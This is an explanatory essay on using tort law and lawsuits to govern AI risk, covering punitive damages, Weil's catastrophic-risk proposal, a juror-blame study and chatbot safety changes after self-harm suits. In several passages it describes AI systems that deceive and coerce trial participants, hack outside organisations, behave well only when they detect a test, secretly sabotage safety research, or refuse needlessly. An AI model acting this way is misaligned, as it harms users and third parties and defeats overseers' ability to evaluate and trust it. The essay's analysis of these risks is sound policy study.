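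American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and neither has much to do with how likely the defendant was to escape liability. Calandrillo (2012) proposes awarding them whenever wrongdoers might escape liability, even if their behaviour was not egregious.

The Supreme Court also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003), it overturned $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that owed $1 million in compensation. According to Oncidi (2003), the Court held that few awards above a single-digit ratio will satisfy due process, and that more than four times the compensation may be close to the constitutional limit. The $20 million in the example is exactly four times the compensation, but if only one victim in 20 collected, the correction would have to be 19 times. Calandrillo thinks a fixed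 ceiling makes no economic sense. The Court's reason, quoted in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, was that people deserve fair notice of how severe a penalty might be. A published formula would arguably give a company better notice than a jury's sense of outrage does.

In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a jury had awarded $79.5 million in punitive damages against a cigarette maker, about 100 times the compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court held that jurors may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not in the case. The economists' correction is meant to make the defendant pay for those people's injuries, so a lawyer who openly asks for it may be asking for something unconstitutional.

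### Gabriel Weil's proposal for catastrophic risk

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* applies the idea to harm so large that nobody could collect damages for it. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such catastrophes. After human extinction there would be no plaintiffs, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid the damages. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million that US regulators use as the value of a life.

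He would therefore make a company pay for the risk when its system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have gone much worse. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them. A few hundred fall ill and sue. They would receive compensation, plus punitive damages for the chance that such a system would have caused a catastrophe. The company presumably thought the system was safe, but Weil doubts that the company could have ruled out a one-in-a-million chance that it wasn't.

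In his illustration, the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. That comes to 100 expected deaths from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second, or roughly $81 billion at the regulators' figure. If the trial participants' compensation totalled $300 million, even punitive damages of nine times that amount would be only $2.7 billion.

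The $81 billion also depends heavily on the estimated chance of extinction, which nobody can measure. If that chance was one in 100,000, the figure is about $800 billion. Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction, and that the way a system failed is evidence of how badly it might have failed. This is a fair answer for pain and suffering, which jurors also have to guess at, but it is less convincing when the experts on each side could reasonably differ by a factor of a thousand.

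Weil's proposal would require two changes in the law. One is for courts to treat the training and deployment of some AI systems as abnormally dangerous, a category that Noema illustrates with dynamite and wild animals. Victims would then not have to prove carelessness. In a negligence case, they have to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system. Courts also consider a narrow range of choices in negligence cases. They ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether the driver needed such a heavy car, and they probably wouldn't ask whether a developer should have built this kind of model at all.

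Weil thinks courts could make this change without departing far from existing law, though he doesn't expect them to. The other change, dropping the requirement of malice or recklessness, is much bigger. He pointed out that courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, whom he called "much more prestigious people than I am". State legislatures could change the rule, and a statute might also give companies the notice that the Supreme Court cares about.

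Even then, the scheme depends on near misses, and the Institute for Law & AI concedes that liability handles uninsurable risks poorly when there are none. Companies might also prevent the small failures without reducing the large risk. For example, a developer could stop its model from lying to clinical-trial participants by blocking that one task, without fixing whatever caused it to lie. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* therefore proposes giving the most weight to harms whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, might be able to identify those harms, but a jury would have to choose between their theories.

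### When the company can't pay or the victim can't sue

A company can't lose more than it has. At $10 million a life, a failure that kills 5,000 people could wipe out a company worth $50 billion, and one that kills 500,000 would cost its owners no more. Weil's damages are meant to come earlier, while the company can still pay, but an award of $81 billion would also bankrupt this company. By February 2026 he was combining these damages with compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). An insurer with billions at stake has a reason to examine the model before anyone is hurt. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, also thinks insurers can press companies to be careful. She adds that insurers need experience of past losses to set accurate premiums, and that people with insurance sometimes take more risks.

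Victims may also not know whom to sue. Lior suggests borrowing market-share liability, which the California Supreme Court developed for women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that many companies sold in identical form. The women couldn't identify the maker decades later, so each company paid according to its share of sales. This approach would compensate victims but do little to deter harm. Suppose ten developers with equal market shares each cause 10 injuries a year, and one spends $20 million on safety work that cuts its own number to two. It still pays a tenth of the industry's total, so its bill falls by only $4 million, from $50 million to $46 million.

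Other harms are spread too thinly for most victims to sue. A chatbot that costs a million users $20 each has done $20 million of damage, as much as four grave injuries, but hardly anyone hires a lawyer over $20. Weil himself thinks a tax works better than lawsuits for pollution, where each person suffers only a little. And the Institute for Law & AI doesn't think anyone could or should hold a lab liable for what its rivals do if its release pushes them to hurry and take less care.

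### Which alignment failures fit a lawsuit

To recover for negligence, a victim normally has to show that the company could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Alignment failures seem to make this difficult, because nobody can predict exactly what a misaligned system will do. Lior answers that companies know misalignment is a general problem with the technology and sell it anyway, so courts should ask only whether they could foresee that general type of risk. Tarnwick could have predicted that a model trained on users' ratings would sometimes agree with them about their medication, even though it couldn't have predicted Marsh's staircase. But there has to be some limit on how general the risk can be, because if "an AI might pursue the wrong goal" is specific enough, every harm an AI system causes is foreseeable and the requirement no longer excludes anything.

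Some alignment failures are much easier to litigate than others:

| Failure | Who could sue | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | the user or the family | a dated log of the conversation |
| An agent breaks into another company's computers | that company | access records and repair bills |
| A model behaves well only when it detects a test | probably nobody, until it injures someone | differences between test results and real use |
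| A model secretly weakens its developer's safety research | the developer, which can't sue itself | flaws in later models, if anyone finds them |

Failures of the second kind have already happened. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations in 2026. Those organisations at least know that they were hacked.

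A model that deceives its evaluators could help its developer in court. Suppose Tarnwick's model gives dangerous medical advice in 9% of real conversations but only 1% of tests, because it recognises most tests. If Marsh sues for negligence, Tarnwick can honestly present its test results, which make the company look careful. Its defence gets stronger as the model gets better at deceiving it. This is a good argument for Weil's stricter form of liability, under which careful testing would be no excuse. Marsh would still have to show that the model had caused his injury, and Filan worried about systems capable enough to do damage without leaving a trace.

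Sabotage of safety research has no outside victim until something else goes wrong. Federal courts don't usually award damages for a risk, so even a researcher who proved the sabotage would have nothing to sue over. A developer with $20 million to spend on safety will therefore save more in damages by preventing self-harm than by preventing sabotage. In most years that is probably the right priority, because people are dying now. But the threat of damages would still favour spending on self-harm prevention if sabotage became the greater danger.

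### When jurors blame the AI

A safer system reduces the damages a developer pays only if juries hold the developer responsible for what the system does. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 199 people in the United States, published in November 2026. Each participant read two of four stories, which involved scammers who used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a man with kidney problems who followed an AI-written weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted business files.

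Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. Of these participants, 36% blamed the AI in at least one story. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again without it.

What happened to that blame varied a good deal. Three participants initially divided the blame for the leaked manuscript the same way, with 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. The last column is based on a $1 million injury, with each defendant paying only its own share.

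| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes all the AI's blame | 10% | 55% | 35% | $550,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $470,000 |
| Company's share shrinks | 25% | 30% | 45% | $300,000 |

In 71 of 97 answers (73%), people shifted some of the AI's blame to the victim or the user, which is unfair if the company ought to take all of it. If it is fair for everyone's share to grow in proportion, people shifted too much to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The second figure is safer to cite because the first includes people who only scaled up their original percentages.

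Even 27% may be too high. People often change their answers slightly when asked the same question twice, and the study had no group that divided the blame again with the AI still included. In two of the stories, the company had done nothing to cause the harm, so moving the AI's share to someone else could be reasonable. Most of the answers that blamed the AI, however, concerned the other two stories. Real jurors also hear lawyers argue and deliberate together.

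Even a modest shift of blame onto users can matter. In the example where courts excuse a careful developer, skipping the safety work costs the developer $25 million in damages. If jurors assign a fifth of the fault to users, the damages drop to $20 million, which only equals the cost of the safety work. In Marsh's case the user and the victim are the same person, so any blame that shifts to him reduces his award, and in some states he gets nothing once his share of the fault reaches half.

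Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. Under this rule, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault, so it matters less if blame moves from a rich company to a user with no money. The rule doesn't help when blame moves to the victim, as it did in 40 of the 97 answers. In 17 of those 40, the user's share grew as well.

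Jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In a third round, the researchers explained rules of this kind to participants and showed them what their percentages would mean in dollars. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had learned only rules without thresholds. A few of those crossings looked deliberate. One person cut the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore his compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

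### Whether lawsuits should govern AI

Solow-Niederman thinks litigation has advantages as a form of regulation. A lawsuit starts from particular facts, draws public attention to a problem and can force companies to disclose information, though not always. When Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, the company tried to move the case to federal court, and the judge ordered it to identify the owners behind its corporate structure. OpenAI chose to go back to state court instead.

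She also worries about which facts courts see. One of Getty's exhibits against Stability AI was a generated picture of two footballers with blended arms and an unnaturally bent leg. The picture's ugliness might sway a judge, although it has no bearing on copyright. Most of the early generative AI suits she studied were in one federal district in California, and many came from successful authors, artists or large companies. Jamison and Chelle (2026), in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, still found many of the cases concentrated in California and New York.

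A court can reward safer design only if it examines the design. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar argue in *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (2024) that courts need to do this even when a case doesn't seem to be about technology. Engineers build complex systems by dividing them into parts and deciding what counts as each part's input and output, and those decisions also assign responsibility. A bad grind is the manufacturer's fault if a coffee machine grinds its own beans, but the customer's problem if the machine takes ground coffee. Tarnwick's engineers may have defined their task as producing replies that users rate highly, which would leave out whether the advice is medically sound. A judge who accepts that definition unknowingly accepts part of Tarnwick's defence.

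Selbst and colleagues think judges avoid such questions because they don't realise that the design matters, or doubt that they are competent to judge it. They point out that judges already examine design in product liability and some copyright cases. This is persuasive evidence that judges are able to assess design, but the lawyers in those cases can usually afford experts. That ability would help judges less in a benefits appeal where neither side has hired an expert.

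The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks courts are the wrong place for this work. Its article *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* says that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on the tort system goes to lawyers and administration. At that rate, victims would receive between $3 million and $4.5 million of the developer's flat $15 million in settlements, and nobody would be safer. The article also argues that vague standards favour large companies, which can afford to defend themselves, and that settlements often keep useful information from the public. It cites asbestos and tobacco, where decades of lawsuits brought justice too late and at enormous expense.

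Its strongest point is that the fear of being sued can make a company too cautious. Suppose the chatbot also helps 30 people a year avoid grave injuries, perhaps by telling them to see a doctor. The developer earns nothing extra for this. If refusing to discuss health at all would cost it $5 million in lost subscriptions, refusing is cheaper than $20 million of safety work. It also prevents all 10 injuries, but 30 people lose the advice that would have protected them. The deterrence argument works only if none of the company's options destroys more value than it protects.

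R Street would rely more on published information, industry standards and competition, which let customers avoid careless developers. That makes sense for someone choosing a chatbot, but it does much less for a pedestrian hit by a car whose software they didn't choose. Weil starts from people like the pedestrian, because their injuries don't affect what customers are willing to pay.

Other critics want regulators to take the lead. In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He told AXRP that a regulator has to know which precautions will work, whereas liability leaves that to the companies, which have most of the expertise. He doesn't object to safety rules as long as people can still sue. A rule that made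 developers publish how often their models fail would demand less of a regulator than a rule prescribing a safe design. It would also give Marsh's lawyer and Tarnwick's the same figure to bargain over.

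## What companies changed after being sued

Families began suing chatbot developers in 2024, so it is too early to tell whether chatbots now injure fewer people. The companies' changes and their dates are easier to establish. Character.AI has announced a series of safety measures since Megan Garcia sued it, and OpenAI has done the same since the Raines sued it. OpenAI has also published some before-and-after measurements.

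| Date | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI adds protections for minors |
| August 2025 | the Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| September 2025 | the Federal Trade Commission questions both companies; bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots; senators propose banning them for minors | OpenAI updates its default model; Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for minors |
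| November 2025 | New York's law takes effect; more families sue OpenAI | Character.AI's limit takes effect |
| January–February 2026 | California's law takes effect; Character.AI settles Garcia's case and four others | OpenAI starts predicting users' ages and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| May 2026 | a California judge is handling the injury cases against OpenAI together | OpenAI announces "safety summaries" |

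Character.AI's first measures included a model for minors that was less likely to produce sensitive content, better detection of harmful messages, and reminders that the characters weren't real people. A year later the company went much further. Nolan (2025) reported that it would end "open-ended" chats for users under 18 by November 25 and introduce a new age-checking system. According to MLex (2025), minors could chat until then, initially for up to two hours a day, and could still make videos with the characters afterwards. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the limit as in force.

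OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains how parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. If OpenAI's software detects signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, a small team reviews the situation and may alert the parents. The company also sends some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes about earlier chats meant to help ChatGPT detect a danger that builds up over several conversations.

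### How much credit lawsuits deserve

Character.AI announced its first measures on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Building and testing a new model for minors takes more than a day, so the work must have started earlier, perhaps because the company knew a lawsuit was coming.

OpenAI's timing is better documented. On the day the Raines sued, the company wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so now. That explains the timing of the announcement, but not of all the work behind it. GPT-5, released earlier that month, gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, according to the same post. In *Our approach to mental health-related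 litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation", but a defendant would probably write that whether or not it was true.

Character.AI announced its limit on open-ended chat a year after Garcia sued and one day after two senators introduced their bill. The company mentioned questions from regulators, while Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) cited pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits. These pressures are hard to separate because one can lead to another. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says several states began investigating the company after the 2024 wrongful-death suit. Garcia's lawsuit may therefore have changed the product by prompting regulators to investigate, even though no court decided whether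 the app was defective.

OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about its parental controls. Both attorneys general were also reviewing the company's restructuring plan at the time, which gave them influence that bereaved families did not have.

Other developers made similar changes without facing the same lawsuits. In August 2025 Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, after Reuters reported on an internal policy that seemed to permit romantic conversations with minors. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), which cites this result, lists suits against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI but none against Anthropic.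 Anthropic may still have been reacting to its competitors' lawsuits.

Lawsuits probably brought some of these changes forward and influenced which harms the companies worked on first. OpenAI's published measurements cover psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence, the main subjects of the early complaints, but not advice about stopping medication. In February 2026 a Seattle woman died of an epileptic seizure after ChatGPT reportedly drew up a plan to reduce her dose, much as in Marsh's case. Her parents sued OpenAI that October.

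The withdrawal of GPT-4o is the hardest change to credit to lawsuits. OpenAI first withdrew it when GPT-5 came out, then restored it because some paying users preferred its warmth. It stayed in ChatGPT for more than five months after the Raines sued. OpenAI (2026) attributed the final withdrawal to low demand, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products.

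### Changes to the model, its surroundings and the company's legal risk

One way to sort these changes is to send the same messages to the old and new versions of a product. If the replies improve, the company has changed the model's behaviour. If the replies stay the same but fewer children see them, or a parent gets an alert, the company has changed the product around the model. If neither the replies nor the audience has changed, the company may only have made itself harder to sue.

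| Change | Effect | Does it improve alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October 2025 model update | different replies to people in distress | yes, if the tests reflect real use |
| Safety summaries | the model has information about earlier danger signs | yes, if it uses them well |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o | users move to other models | only if those models behave better |
| Character.AI's limit for minors | fewer minors use open-ended chat | no, but it reduces exposure |
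| Age prediction and parental controls | stricter settings for teenagers, alerts to parents | partly |
| Disclaimers and terms of service | users have notice of the risks | very little |
| Licences for training data | rights holders get paid | no |

Changing the product without changing the model can still save lives. Sewell Setzer's therapist didn't know about Character.AI, and an alert to his parents might have given them a chance to intervene. But a teenager has to agree to link accounts with a parent and can unlink them later, though the parent is then notified. Age limits also have gaps. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages. If 500,000 minors had registered as adults and the checks caught 80% of them, 100,000 would still be having the same conversations.

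Disclaimers are cheaper and can work well in court. Warnings helped OpenAI win the Walters defamation case, although they did not make ChatGPT's summary accurate. Licences have even less to do with how a model behaves. After the Bartz settlement, developers have a good reason to buy books instead of downloading pirated copies, but a model trained on the same text will behave the same either way.

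Some safety measures may increase a company's legal risk, because plaintiffs can use what its staff learn from monitoring. The alerts to parents are therefore some evidence that OpenAI also wanted to prevent harm, or at least feared regulators and bad publicity more than the extra liability.

### OpenAI's before-and-after figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three kinds of evidence about the October model update. The company estimated how much less often the model broke its guidelines in real use, had clinicians compare the model's replies with GPT-4o's, and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category.

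| Subject | Fall in bad replies, real use | Fall in bad replies, clinicians' ratings | Good replies, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

In the first row, bad replies fell from 73% to 8% on the automated test, a drop of 89%. The clinicians saw a drop of only 39%, even though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o rather than the first version of GPT-5. The two evaluations used different conversations, which may explain part of the difference. But OpenAI also used its written guidelines both to train the model and to score it, so the model could have learned to meet the guidelines without giving replies a psychiatrist would approve of. The clinicians' ratings are therefore safer to cite,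 although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI didn't say how common bad replies were in real use before the update. Suppose a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. If 100,000 of them had been getting bad replies, a 65% reduction would help 65,000 people a week, but if only 1,000 had been, it would help 650.

The May 2026 announcement has a similar gap. OpenAI reported that safe replies improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, but it did not give the starting rate. The rate could have risen from 30% to 45%, which would leave more than half the replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%.

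### An independent test with 7,400 conversations

In June and July 2026, Peart and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether six models would detect distress that a user mentions only in passing. With three mental health support workers, they wrote nine versions of an everyday conversation, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, each at three levels of severity. Over 21 messages, the user asks for help with things like cooking or replying to a friend.

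Each version contains five warning signs, such as poor sleep, loss of appetite and withdrawal from friends. Depending on the run, the signs came all together in the last message or one at a time in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a good assistant should respond, from gently suggesting help to putting the task aside to deal with the user's safety. When the two disagreed, the researchers used the lower standard.

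| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested help, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |

GPT-5.5's 3% is less bad than it looks, because the last column shows that the model usually suggested some kind of help. The support workers wanted a firmer response in eight of the nine scenarios. Spreading out the signs almost never changed what the workers expected, so the fall from 59% to 3% is a better measure of the problem than the 3% alone.

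The researchers evaluated only the reply to the last message, so a model that urged the user to see a doctor at message 11 but didn't repeat the advice at message 21 would have got no credit for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, did the scoring, and Anthropic's models came out best. One of the researchers rescored 80 replies without seeing the user's message, and the results closely matched Claude's, which makes serious favouritism unlikely.

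Peart and colleagues also tested the models without the system prompts, filters and memory that companies add to their products, so the chatbots people use may do better or worse. The test did not include ChatGPT's safety summaries, for instance.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the company concentrated on acute danger while the Oxford researchers deliberately chose signs that fell short of a crisis. The researchers suggest that developers concentrate on explicit crises because a reply to a clear statement of suicidal intent is easier to specify, test and defend. The California and New York laws also focus on users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. This explanation is plausible, but still conjecture. The best results came from a company that had not faced the same lawsuits, so something other than litigation must explain a good deal of the difference between models.

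The test also didn't compare models from before and after the lawsuits. The paper cites a study by Wei and colleagues that comes closer to that comparison. In simulated conversations with indirect signs of suicide risk, GPT-4o mentioned the risk in 8.3% of replies and GPT-5 in 41.7%. If that was the GPT-5 released in early August 2025, the improvement came before the Raines sued. Because GPT-4o was still available to developers, someone could run the Oxford conversations on it and on GPT-5.5 to measure the change directly.

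### What lawsuits made public

A complaint can reveal facts about a system long before a judge rules. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (2025) reported that, according to the Raines' complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as he did. The count is alarming, but it would include replies that urged him to get help, so it is hard to interpret without the full conversations. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal in November 2025, and according to OpenAI, the family later chose to keep only part of them secret.

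State lawsuits have also produced information about Character.AI's users. In a notice, a group of attorneys general cited company records from Kentucky's complaint that showed more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). These disclosures help regulators and other plaintiffs even if the original case settles.

Lawsuits have continued since the companies made their changes. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, including the one over the death of Mathias Habib that April. He died after the model update and the parental controls were introduced, but one death can't show that these changes had no effect.

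### Insurers and investors

Lawsuits can also affect companies through their insurance. In *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, Henson writes that ordinary business policies leave large gaps in coverage for chatbot injuries. They typically don't cover mental or emotional harm, and they exclude intentional and sexual misconduct. Henson expects demand for specialised policies but says their scope and price are still uncertain.

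In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to their policies. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising out of generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for personal or advertising injury, which includes defamation.

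An exclusion like this applies however well the system behaves, so it doesn't reward a safer system. A hospital that loses cover for Tarnwick's chatbot may stop using it. An insurer that covered the chatbot and charged less for good results on a test like the Oxford one would give Tarnwick a reason to improve it, but it is uncertain whether such policies will become common.

Public companies also have to tell investors about significant risks, including lawsuits. Alphabet and Meta both warn in their annual reports that AI could expose them to legal claims. These warnings are usually too general to reveal a particular fault. They also reduce legal risk by helping protect the company from shareholders who later say it hid the danger.

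### Unwanted effects

When OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o, it acknowledged that ChatGPT needed work on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". It didn't blame lawsuits, and developers had the same problem before families began to sue, so any link to litigation is conjecture. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without safety summaries, which suggests that the summaries didn't make ordinary conversations worse.

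Another worry is that employees will stop writing down safety problems because plaintiffs could obtain the documents. They have an incentive to stop, since the employee's warning email in Marsh's case would be some of the best evidence against Tarnwick. But the claim that developers now write less is conjecture, and what they publish can't confirm or refute it. OpenAI published more about its handling of mental health after the Raines sued than before, but its staff could still have become more guarded in their emails.

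Companies may also worry that fixing a product amounts to admitting it was defective. Federal courts reduce this risk by barring plaintiffs from using a later improvement to prove negligence or a defect, though they may admit it to show that a safer design was possible if the company denies it. California's courts apply this protection to negligence but not to strict product liability. If the judge handling the California cases decides that ChatGPT is a product, the families may be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence against the company.

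Lawsuits have led to some documented secrecy, including the sealed transcripts and confidential settlement terms in Garcia's case. It is harder to tell whether they also make developers less willing to discuss known faults. OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations helps any plaintiff whose case involves long conversations. A cautious lawyer might advise against another such admission, but staying silent about a known danger would strengthen a failure-to-warn claim.

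Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how fragile voluntary changes can be. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026, and planned to auction its platform on December 1. The sale would include private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). In November, Oregon's attorney general got the court to appoint a monitor to review the sale of users' data (Ally Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). Forty-two attorneys general were opposing the sale of the chats by November 26 (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

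The attorneys general had already warned in October that the company's limits for minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. A buyer that did so could again allow minors to have the kind of conversations Garcia had sued over. Because the terms of her settlement are secret, the public can't tell whether they cover such a reversal.
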